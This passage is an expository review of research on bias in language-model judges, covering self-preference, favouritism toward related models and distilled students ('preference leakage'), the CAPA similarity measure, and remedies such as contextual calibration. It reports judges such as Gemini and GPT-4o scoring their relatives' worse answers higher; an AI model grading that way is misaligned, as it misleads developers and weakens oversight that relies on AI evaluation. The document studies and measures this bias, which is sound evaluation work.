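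For scale, the team looked at AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate, as judged by a language model. In May 2026, the median gap between neighbors in its top ten was 1.09 percentage points. Win rate and lift are different quantities, but a bias of several points could reorder models this close together.

### Familiar text

A likely explanation for the lift is that relatives' text is more familiar to the judge. A language model can calculate how probable each token (a word or part of a word) is in any piece of text. The team had the judges do this for the first 400 characters of every answer. The judges gave a typical token a probability of about 0.50 in a relative's answer and about 0.25 in an unrelated model's answer.

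The judges also tended to choose the answer that was more predictable to them. Adding predictability to a regression that already accounted for overall quality, style and length reduced the coefficient for being related from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Being related raised the odds of support by about 35% before the adjustment and about 12% after it, which was still statistically significant. A broader measure of how similar two models' writing is in style and meaning didn't predict the verdicts, so predictability seems to capture something more specific than general resemblance.

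The regression can't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Being related and being predictable overlap heavily, so a regression can attribute the effect of one to the other. Suppose a judge and a related model both learned from the same data that a good answer opens with a direct recommendation. The judge would rate that opening highly and also find it predictable, but the predictability wouldn't be the reason for the rating. The 61% also isn't a share of the cause because coefficients in this kind of regression can change size whenever researchers add another variable.

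Showing that familiarity is the cause would require changing how predictable a text is to the judge without changing its quality. *Beyond the Surface* comes closest so far, with two tests of self-preference. Both measured how much more often a judge picked its own answers than outside models picked those same answers. In the first test, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style. The gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base model Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Wording evidently matters, although the rewriting may also have reduced differences in quality.

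In the other test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B received the same post-training data. The resulting judges favored themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the assistants that Meta and Alibaba had made from the same base models. We'd expect this if familiarity matters, because models that learn to write alike should find each other's text more familiar. But neither test measured how predictable the text was or whether judges favored other models in their family. I think familiarity is the best available explanation for family preference, but nobody has tested it directly.

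### Whether relatives deserve the extra credit

Preferring familiar text isn't necessarily a mistake. A capable model may find a correct answer predictable because it knows the answer. A judge may also notice merits in answers from its own family that other judges miss. If so, the lift would be a sign of good judgment.

The strongest support for this view comes from Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote *Beyond the Surface*), who tested models on questions with checkable answers. Stronger models favored themselves more and were usually right to. When Llama 3 70B preferred its own answer on a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 95% of the time, and the rate for Qwen2.5-72B was slightly higher. On code and exam questions, both models' rates were between 81% and 89%.

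These percentages are weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem, because a model can reach a high figure just by writing good answers. If a judge always picked its own answer without reading the other one, and its answer was correct in 95% of disagreements, then 95% of its self-preference would count as deserved. The cases where the judge's own answer was wrong are more revealing. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 73% of those cases on exam questions, and even more often in mathematics.

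Roytburg and colleagues showed that most of this isn't favoritism either, by comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats another model's equally wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 had appeared to prefer its own work, but with this control it chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries. Some of the effect remained for Qwen2.5-72B, which favored its own wrong answers by 20 points more than the control in their version of the mathematics test and by 19 points more on exam questions. The mathematics figure comes from only 20 problems.

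The control also casts doubt on step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they tested this with their control. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's excess preference for its own wrong answers was 9.4 points without reasoning and 18.9 with it. Reasoning may make a model a better judge overall but leave it just as biased toward its own answers, or more so, in the cases it still gets wrong.

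Poor judgment can also look like favoritism in the four-family panel. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will give every family about 0.5. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them 0.421. The Yi judge gave them 0.497, about what a poor judge would give them without any favoritism. Good judgment could have a similar effect for Qwen, which was the most consistent judge and had the strongest answers. A consistent judge spreads its scores further apart, so Qwen may have given its own answers more support simply because it judged better. The regression with human scores allowed for differences in how strongly each judge's scores rose with quality, but a comparison between judges doesn't.

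Poor judgment can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the Gemma judge's verdicts. The other judges considered Gemma's answers below average, and the Gemma judge was the least consistent of the four. Poor judgment alone should have raised its support for Gemma to just under 0.5, but its support was 0.543. If its verdicts conflicted as often on pairs with a Gemma answer as on other pairs, it chose Gemma in about 70% of the pairs where its verdicts were consistent. Poor judgment also doesn't explain why the overall lift tripled in the pairs where judges were consistent. If the judges had agreed about quality and differed only in how reliably they recognized it, the lift should have shrunk in those pairs.

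Roytburg and colleagues have one indirect result on family preference. Some of the equally wrong answers in their control came from other models in the judge's family. If judges strongly favored those models' mistakes, removing these answers should have made self-preference look noticeably larger, but it changed the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. Because those models wrote only some of the control answers, a modest family preference could still have gone unnoticed.

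For some judges, there is direct evidence that the extra credit is undeserved. On IFEval, a program can check which of two answers followed more of the instructions. Pombal and colleagues counted how often each judge scored the worse answer higher, and compared the rate when that answer came from the judge's own family with the rate when it came from an unrelated model. The family rate was 1.12 times as high for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.16 times for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.34 times for gpt-oss-120B. For the other nine judges, the ratio was not clearly above 1. For Haiku and gpt-oss-120B, the ratio for the judge's own answers was only 1.09, so including those answers can't have raised the family average.

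The objection is largely right about how strong models treat their own answers to questions with checkable solutions, but it is harder to apply to the four families. For every lift to be fully deserved, each judge would have to correctly recognize merits in its relatives that the other three judges missed, while missing the merits those judges correctly recognized in their own relatives. That is conceivable for open-ended requests, where tastes differ and no program can check the answer. But a developer comparing two models would still get different results from different judges, and couldn't tell from the verdicts which judge was right.

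## Judges scoring students trained by their relatives

Models from one developer may share training data, methods and sometimes a base model, so the four-family panel can't show which of these makes a judge favor a relative. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created the relationship themselves by training small models on a large model's answers, then had the large model judge the small ones. They define "preference leakage" as a judge's favoritism toward a student whose training data was written by the judge itself or by a related model.

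### Three teachers and six students

The teachers were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 and since superseded. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each teacher's answers, which produced six students. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The team chose base models because a ready-made assistant might already have learned from another company's model.

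The students answered 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0. The teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs, so no judge scored its own text. The two students in each pair had the same base model and differed only in whose answers they had learned from. Any similarity between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, for example, therefore applies equally to both students in a pair.

### The preference leakage score

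The score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students:

Score = ½ × [(W₁ − A₁)/A₁ + (W₂ − A₂)/A₂]

W₁ is the win rate judge 1 gives its own student, and A₁ is the average of the win rates the two judges give that student. W₂ and A₂ are the same quantities for judge 2 and its student.

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges. Its teacher's figure is 10 percentage points above that average, which makes it 20% higher. This is true for both students, so the score is 20%.

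On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a 55.1% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave that same GPT-4o student 36.8%, for a score of 18.4%. As in the four-family panel, both judges scored the same answers, so quality can't explain the gap.

If there are no ties and the students are evenly matched, the score equals the judges' disagreement in percentage points. The same disagreement produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. For example, a disagreement of 20 points gives a score of 20% if each student wins half the time on average, but 31% if one student wins 80% of the time on average.

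Ties also inflate the Arena-Hard score, which counts only outright wins. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the published score is 28.7%, but it falls to 17.7% if each tie counts as half a win. That is close to the 18.4% from AlpacaEval, which has no ties. When the team reworded the judges' instructions, the AlpacaEval scores changed by less than 3 points, while one Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

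### Most of the bias came from Gemini

The team later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making six pairs of judges. The table gives each pair's average score on the two benchmarks.

| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
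| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −2.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama are the exception among the original three pairs, showing at most a weak effect. Their lowest published score, −6.7% for the Mistral students on Arena-Hard, seems to be an error, since the win rates in the paper's first version give −1.5%. The other three results are between 1.0% and 2.3%. Counting ties as half a win raises the Qwen result on Arena-Hard to 8.5% but leaves the others below 3%.

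In that first version, Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o also favored Llama's style, which offset its preference for its own student. They pointed to older data in which GPT-4 had chosen Llama 2 slightly more often than people did. Their own human ratings don't support this. Three annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and gave Llama's student a 38% win rate against GPT-4o's student, while GPT-4o gave it only 32.2%.

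The human ratings suggest a simpler explanation, that some judges are more biased than others. The table shows how each judge rated its own student on those 100 questions.

| Judge | Opposing student's teacher | Own student's win rate, from the judge | From people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o | 59.8% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | 58.4% | 53% |
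| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 67.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 27.9% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 | 39.0% | 36% |

Gemini overrated its own student by 13 points in one comparison and 19 in the other, and GPT-4o overrated its own by 5 or 6. Llama underrated its student in one comparison and slightly overrated it in the other. These comparisons used only 100 questions, so GPT-4o's overrating could be due to chance, but the full set of 805 questions gives a similar result. On the full set, the Llama judge split its votes almost equally between the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o gave its own student 5.6 points more than Llama did, and Gemini gave its own 12.7 points more than Llama did.

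Gemini's 19-point excess against Llama's student may not all be favoritism. Gemini also rated Llama's student 14 points lower than people did when the opponent was GPT-4o's student, so it seems to rate that student's answers lower than people do whoever the opponent is. The 13-point excess against GPT-4o's student is better evidence of favoritism, because people rated Gemini's and GPT-4o's students about equally.

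The six pairs support the same explanation. If we treat each pair's score as the sum of two biases, one for each model, the best-fitting values are about 18 points for Gemini, 7 for GPT-4o, zero for Claude and −3 for Llama. We would then expect GPT-4o and Llama to score about 4%, which is not far from what the team found. This would explain that pair's score, but it would also mean that we can't treat the high scores in the table as typical of judges in general.

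### Closer relatives, stronger favoritism

Li and colleagues tested whether the degree of relatedness matters by varying the link between the judges and the students' training data. They ran this test only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

- Same model: the judge wrote the student's training answers.
- Inheritance: the judge taught a student, that student wrote new answers, and a second Mistral model learned from those. The judge then scored the second model, in effect a grandstudent. In one version both generations learned from the same prompts, and in the other the prompts were different.
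- Same series: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash taught the students, but GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them.
- Different series of one family: the teachers stayed the same, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged.

| Link between judge and training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
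| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that closer lineage means stronger favoritism. The first row and the last two use the same students of GPT-4o and Gemini and differ only in the judges, so differences in the students' training can't explain why the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% and then 2.8%.

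The results for the grandstudents are harder to fit into a simple gradient. These models weren't trained on any text written by the judge, yet most or all of its bias toward them remained. The differences between 19.3%, 22.3% and 23.6% probably mean little, given how much a change in the judging instructions can move a score. Adding another generation of students hardly changed the bias, though replacing the judge with a sibling changed it a lot. A developer who trains a model on text from an openly available student could therefore end up with a model favored by a judge the developer has never used.

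The lowest score may make lineage look more important than it is, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weaker models. Two poor judges would both score the students near 50% even if each somewhat preferred its relatives. Poor judgment is less likely to explain the fall to 8.9%, because GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were capable judges.

The gradient also comes from the pair of judges with the highest score in the original experiment. Gemini accounted for most of that pair's bias, so the table may largely describe how a preference varied among Gemini models. Running the same test with Claude and Llama would show whether the pattern is general, but their scores for direct students are near zero, which leaves little room for a decline.

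The bias doesn't depend on one choice of student, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini. The team trained 13 students from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and every average score fell between 23.4% and 35.4%. Within each family, smaller students generally had higher scores. The paper's first version concluded that larger students attract more bias, but it compared only Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 14B. The bias also appeared in Chinese, at 32.1% for a Qwen3 8B student, compared with 25.7% in English.

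### Shared training data and shared base models

The student models in *Preference Leakage* were related to their judges only through training data. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of relationship with newer models while building a coach for dental hygiene students. They trained IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges then graded the two coaches' answers to 200 scenarios on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

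Two of the judges, Qwen and Granite, each belonged to the same model family as one of the coaches. DeShong and colleagues compared the gap between the coaches in each judge's scores with the gap in scores from Gemma 4 31B, which was related to neither coach. Neither judge clearly favored its relative on any of the seven qualities. On correctness, the Qwen judge was less favorable to the Qwen coach than Gemma was.

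We might expect this if favoritism depends mainly on the text a model learned to imitate, since both coaches had learned to write like Claude. But the test could easily have missed a modest bias, because many scores were close to the maximum and, with 200 answers per coach, the margins of error were several points.

The team also checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 favored the coaches because Claude had written their training data. Each coach came in three versions, trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favored coaches for learning from Claude, its scores should have risen relative to those of GPT-6.1 Sol as the number of examples grew. Across 14 comparisons, its relative scores clearly rose in three and clearly fell in six, and no quality showed the expected rise for both coaches.

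This is weaker evidence against preference leakage than it looks. Even the smallest training set might have been enough for a coach to learn Claude's style, in which case more examples would add nothing. No coach learned from another teacher, so we can't make the direct comparison that *Preference Leakage* makes. We'd also expect this result if Claude judges have little of this bias, as the results from the six pairs of judges suggest.

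### What the student picks up

Li and colleagues tried three ways of passing a teacher's influence to a Mistral student, again with GPT-4o and Gemini. Supervised fine-tuning gave the score of 23.6%. For the second method, they trained the student on human-written conversations, had the teachers choose between pairs of answers, and then used direct preference optimization to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This gave a score of 5.2%. The third method, which put four of a teacher's answers in the prompt as examples without any training, gave −2.7%.

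It is surprising that teaching a student what the judge prefers produced so much less bias than teaching it to write like the judge. If a judge rewarded a student for sharing its opinions about good answers, learning from its choices should have worked well. The result suggests that the bias comes mostly from imitated text. However, the methods also differed in how much they changed the student, and the team didn't measure that. (Reward models learn from choices too, and whether they inherit values from their base models is a separate question.)

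The bias can appear even when a student learns only partly from the judge. When the team mixed a teacher's answers with human-written text or with answers from many other models, the score rose with the teacher's share of the data. There was no clear threshold below which the bias vanished.

To see which features of the text mattered, the team had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

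| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format cut the score by nearly half for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Li and colleagues conclude that style and format matter most and wording only a little. That fits the Llama and Gemini pair, where removing wording barely changed the score, but it fits the GPT-4o and Gemini pair less well, because removing wording cut their score by more than a third.

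Any rewrite by Qwen3 8B makes the answers more alike, whatever the instructions, and the test had no version for comparison in which Qwen only reworded the answers. The separate effects of style, format and wording are therefore uncertain. The team also didn't remove all three together, which might have shown whether the remaining bias comes from content, such as which points a student includes.

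Other work also suggests that students copy more than vocabulary from their teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from the student's output. Sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb, helped identify the teacher, but shared phrases were unreliable. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that such patterns persist in students after special formatting markers are removed from the training data. Neither study measured whether judges reward these patterns.

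Judges seem able to favor their students without recognizing them. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether its own student had written an answer, and the judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judges had to pick their student's answer from two, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. But when the team trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, to identify which of three students had written an answer, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

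The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because BERT was trained on thousands of labeled answers and the judges were given none. It shows that the students' answers contain plenty of evidence about their teachers, but it doesn't show that the judges can't detect that evidence. Llama's 29.8% is too low to look like guessing. Its students were the weakest, so it may have attributed the better answer to its own student. Gemini was the most biased judge but had no useful ability to identify its students, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition causes the bias.

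Familiarity is a more promising explanation, as it was for the four-family panel. But it works only if the judge prefers predictable text, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found little sign that post-training teaches judges to do so. In the study, versions from each training stage of two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories. Later versions wrote stories that were increasingly predictable to their own family's final model. As judges, however, the post-trained models were less than one percentage point more likely than their base models to choose the more predictable story, though the data can't exclude an increase of about 5 points.

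Zephyr's judges leaned slightly toward the less predictable story. These results are evidence against a general preference for predictable writing, at least among small models judging fiction. They don't rule out familiarity as a cause of family preference, because each judge evaluated only stories from the other family, and the GPT-4o and Gemini judges were far more capable than these.

The preference leakage score also varied with the kind of question: it was 7.7% for mathematics, 21.0% for writing and 31.4% for programming. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to subjective questions leaving more room for bias. The mathematics score fits that explanation, but the programming score fits less well, because a program can test whether code works. Perhaps the judges responded to comments, explanations and layout instead of working through the code. Li and colleagues also sorted the judges'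 stated reasons into categories such as factuality and creativity, but the scores ranged only from 27.9% to 32.4%, which is too narrow a range to support a distinction between objective and subjective reasons.

### Leaderboards and remedies

Preference leakage may affect public rankings, but the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which used GPT-4 Preview as its judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Among 41 models on both, the three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, while GPT-4 Preview itself ranked one place higher. The researchers take this as a sign that leakage can matter more than self-preference.

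The leaderboard result is consistent with preference leakage but adds little evidence for it. It covers four models, and a shift of one or two places is common when two leaderboards use different questions and judges. The team didn't report how far models with no link to GPT-4 typically moved. Vicuna also learned from ChatGPT before the judge existed, so its link to the judge resembles the more distant relationships in the earlier test, where the scores were low.

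The team had more success with a remedy. They collected existing human-labeled comparisons involving GPT-4 and models trained on its outputs, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They measured "error bias", the rate at which the judge wrongly chose the related answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. Suppose people preferred the related answer in 100 comparisons and the other answer in another 100. If the judge wrongly chose the related answer 30 times and wrongly rejected it 12 times, the error bias would be 18 percentage points.

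| Method | Error bias |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusts its verdicts to correct for it. Applying the same correction to every comparison made the bias worse, which suggests that the size of the bias varies a lot with the material. Paraphrasing didn't help either, although rewriting had nearly halved the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini in another test. The two tests used different judges, answers and rewriting methods, which may explain the conflicting results, but the conflict still makes rewriting hard to recommend.

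The calibration result is preliminary because it covers one judge and the paper describes the comparisons in two incompatible ways. In the main text, one answer in each comparison comes from a student of GPT-4. In the appendix, one comes from GPT-4 itself and the other from a student, which would make the experiment largely a test of self-preference. Calibration also requires a suitable set of comparisons for each new kind of task, and the user has to know that the judge and the student are related.

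Another remedy is to keep related judges off the panel. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, does not let a judge score a model from its own vendor. *CoEval* argues that family preference then can't affect the ranking, however strong it is. This works for relatives that share a vendor, but not for those related only by distillation. GPT-4o could still judge a Mistral model trained on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. To exclude such a judge, an evaluator would need to know where the training data came from, or infer it from the text with a classifier like the one Li and colleagues trained.

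## Judges that favor models sharing their mistakes

An evaluator who keeps judges from scoring models by the same vendor is using the vendor to predict favoritism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) instead tried using functional similarity, or how often two models make the same mistakes. This depends only on the models' answers, not on who built them, so two models from the same company can be less similar than two from different companies.

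### How CAPA measures similarity

The simplest measure of how similar two models are is the share of questions on which they give the same answer, but it makes any two accurate models look similar. Two models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on about 81% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

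Suppose a judge and two other models, X and Y, each answer 60 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. X usually makes the same mistakes as the judge, while Y usually makes different ones.

| | Judge and X | Judge and Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 24 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 20 |
| Only one right | 20 | 20 |

The calculation has three steps:

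1. Observed agreement is the share of questions with the same answer, right or wrong. It is 74% for X and 60% for Y.
2. Expected agreement is what unrelated models of this accuracy would reach. Both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. With three wrong options to choose from, they would pick the same one a third of the time, which adds 5.3%. The total is 41.3%.
3. CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). This gives 0.56 for X and 0.32 for Y.

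A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1. An older measure, error consistency, treats two models as agreeing whenever both miss a question, so it gives X and Y the same score of 0.58.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability a model assigns to each option, not just its top choice. If one model assigns two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another assigns them 0.7 and 0.3, their observed agreement on that question is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. In step 2, the average probability a model assigns to the correct option replaces its accuracy.

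Unrelated models can still score above zero, because questions vary in difficulty and some have a tempting wrong answer. Step 2 doesn't account for this, since it assumes that an unrelated model is equally likely to miss every question.

### Nine judges without an answer key

Goel and colleagues ran the judging experiment on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions in 14 subjects, keeping only those that make sense without their answer options. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without access to the correct answers. These models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced nearly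 all of them.

In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

Multiple-choice accuracy may understate how good the small Qwen model's free answers were, which makes the case less clear-cut. When a panel of five judges marked the free answers with access to the correct options, the post-trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well for their multiple-choice accuracy. Three of the five judges were Qwen or Gemma models, but having the correct options left them little room for favoritism.

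Across all the models, the judges' scores correlated with CAPA at 0.84 on average, though the appendix gives 0.9. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. Controlling for multiple-choice accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.65 (Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma judges). It remained statistically significant for all nine judges, although the interval for Llama 3.3 70B ran from 0.03 to 0.60. At a given accuracy, a CAPA value 0.1 higher was associated with a score 4 to 12 percentage points higher, depending on the judge.

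Similarity and family overlap in this experiment. The regression doesn't control for family, and 14 of the 39 models were from Qwen, so family preference could produce part of the correlation for the Qwen judges. The best evidence for an effect of similarity comes from the Mistral judge, Ministral 8B. None of the 39 models came from Mistral, yet this judge's scores correlated with similarity at 0.60 after controlling for accuracy.

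### Judges repeating their own mistakes

Goel and colleagues compare their result to affinity bias, the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates who resemble them. But a judge can favor models that share its mistakes without preferring similar models. A judge without an answer key has to work out the answer itself, and if it gets the question wrong, it will mark the same wrong answer as correct whoever wrote it.

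Suppose the judge in the example above passes every answer that matches its own. It scores X at 74% and Y at 60%, although both deserve 60%. These scores are the observed agreement from step 1, so rearranging the formula for CAPA gives

score = expected + CAPA × (1 − expected)

Among equally accurate models, the score must then rise with CAPA. With ten options and accuracies between 40% and 60%, a 0.1 increase in CAPA should raise the score by 6 to 8 points, and the average increase across the nine judges was 6.7 points. The comparison is rough because CAPA came from multiple-choice answers while the judges read free-form ones, but it leaves little need to assume that judges also prefer related models.

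*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed that matching answers are enough to produce family favoritism, even when the judge reads no text. The study took existing multiple-choice answers from 71 models and used one model, the judge, as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had missed.

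The real judges may have done more than match answers. Giving them the answer key would help test this, because it should remove most of the favoritism that comes from shared mistakes but not a preference for related models. Lin's two judges usually had the official answers and showed no favoritism, but Lin didn't test them for favoritism without the answers.

One result is weak evidence against this explanation. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with their votes for other models' wrong answers, then repeated the comparison using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge. If judges favor answers that share their mistakes, they should have voted for these answers more often, and the measured self-preference should have shrunk. The results were about the same, though noisier. The evidence is weak because many answers in the original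 comparison may already have shared the judge's mistake.

### Shared beliefs and familiar style

The older explanation is that judges prefer familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges favored text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. This finding doesn't show whether judges favor a familiar style or shared mistakes, because a judge will also find a wrong answer predictable if it would have given that answer itself.

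Writing style had less chance to affect the results of the MMLU-Pro experiment. CAPA is calculated from multiple-choice answers, which contain no prose, and a program extracted the final response from each free-form answer before the judge marked it.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested style and belief separately. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their choices. They then judged pairs of answers in which only one had the right option. When the judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two words in it with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. The same edits had much less effect when the judge had written neither answer, so a loss of quality from the edits can't be the main reason.

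Style does not fully explain self-preference. When each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both texts were in the judge's style, self-preference went up. The main remaining difference between the two answers was the option each defended, and the judge favored the one it agreed with.

They also tested the two causes against each other by pairing each option with reasoning written by the other model. The three stronger judges, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3, became more willing to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with their own reasoning. The two weaker judges became less willing. Style may therefore matter more for strong judges, although a strong model may also have written a better argument for the correct option than its competitor did.

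Shared mistakes poorly explain some of the favoritism toward student models in Li and colleagues' experiment on preference leakage. The favoritism was weakest in mathematics, where a shared wrong answer should matter most. The two students in each pair had the same base model, so they may have made similar mathematical mistakes and differed mostly in style. Shared mistakes and style both seem to contribute to favoritism, and their importance probably depends on the task.

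### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

If shared mistakes cause favoritism, that favoritism could grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, which measures how similar models' mistakes are, rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects.

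The trend was steeper for post-trained models than for base models. One comparison suggests why brand names can mislead. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes both Falcon3 7B and Falcon3 Mamba 7B, but the two have different internal designs. The table shows how similar Falcon3 7B was to Falcon3 Mamba 7B and to two models from outside the family.

| CAPA with Falcon3 7B | Base models | Post-trained models |
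| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon3 Mamba 7B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Before post-training, Falcon3 7B's mistakes were most similar to those of its sibling model. Afterward, they were more similar to those of the two models from other families than to its sibling's. The researchers suggest that developers may be post-training their models on similar data.

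Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models make more similar mistakes. When two models in their 71-model judging test both got a question wrong, their wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 open models answering questions with more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

In the group of 71, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 13.5 percentage points more of the questions both missed than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Among the 349 open models, a shared company added more than accuracy did, 6.6 points compared with 5. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers know of no public link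 between them. Two Llama models, one based on the other, matched on 97%.

Strong models can also appear to share a mistake when the answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that faulty MMLU-Pro keys have spread to later benchmarks. Suppose 5% of the keys on a ten-option test are wrong and two models are otherwise unrelated. The faulty keys raise the models' CAPA to only about 0.05 if each scores 60%, but to about 0.46 if each scores 90%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% in the judging experiment, so faulty keys probably explain little of the trend among the 130 models, but they could badly distort the same test on current models.

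Question difficulty is another possible confounder, since strong models may all miss the same hard questions. Goel and colleagues found similar CAPA values for easy and hard questions, with a slight rise for the hardest. Preferences for certain answer letters can also make models look related on multiple-choice tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that such a preference was the largest pattern in shared errors across 24 models, beyond overall skill, but that it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. If mostly weak models have these preferences, they would hide the trend instead of creating it.

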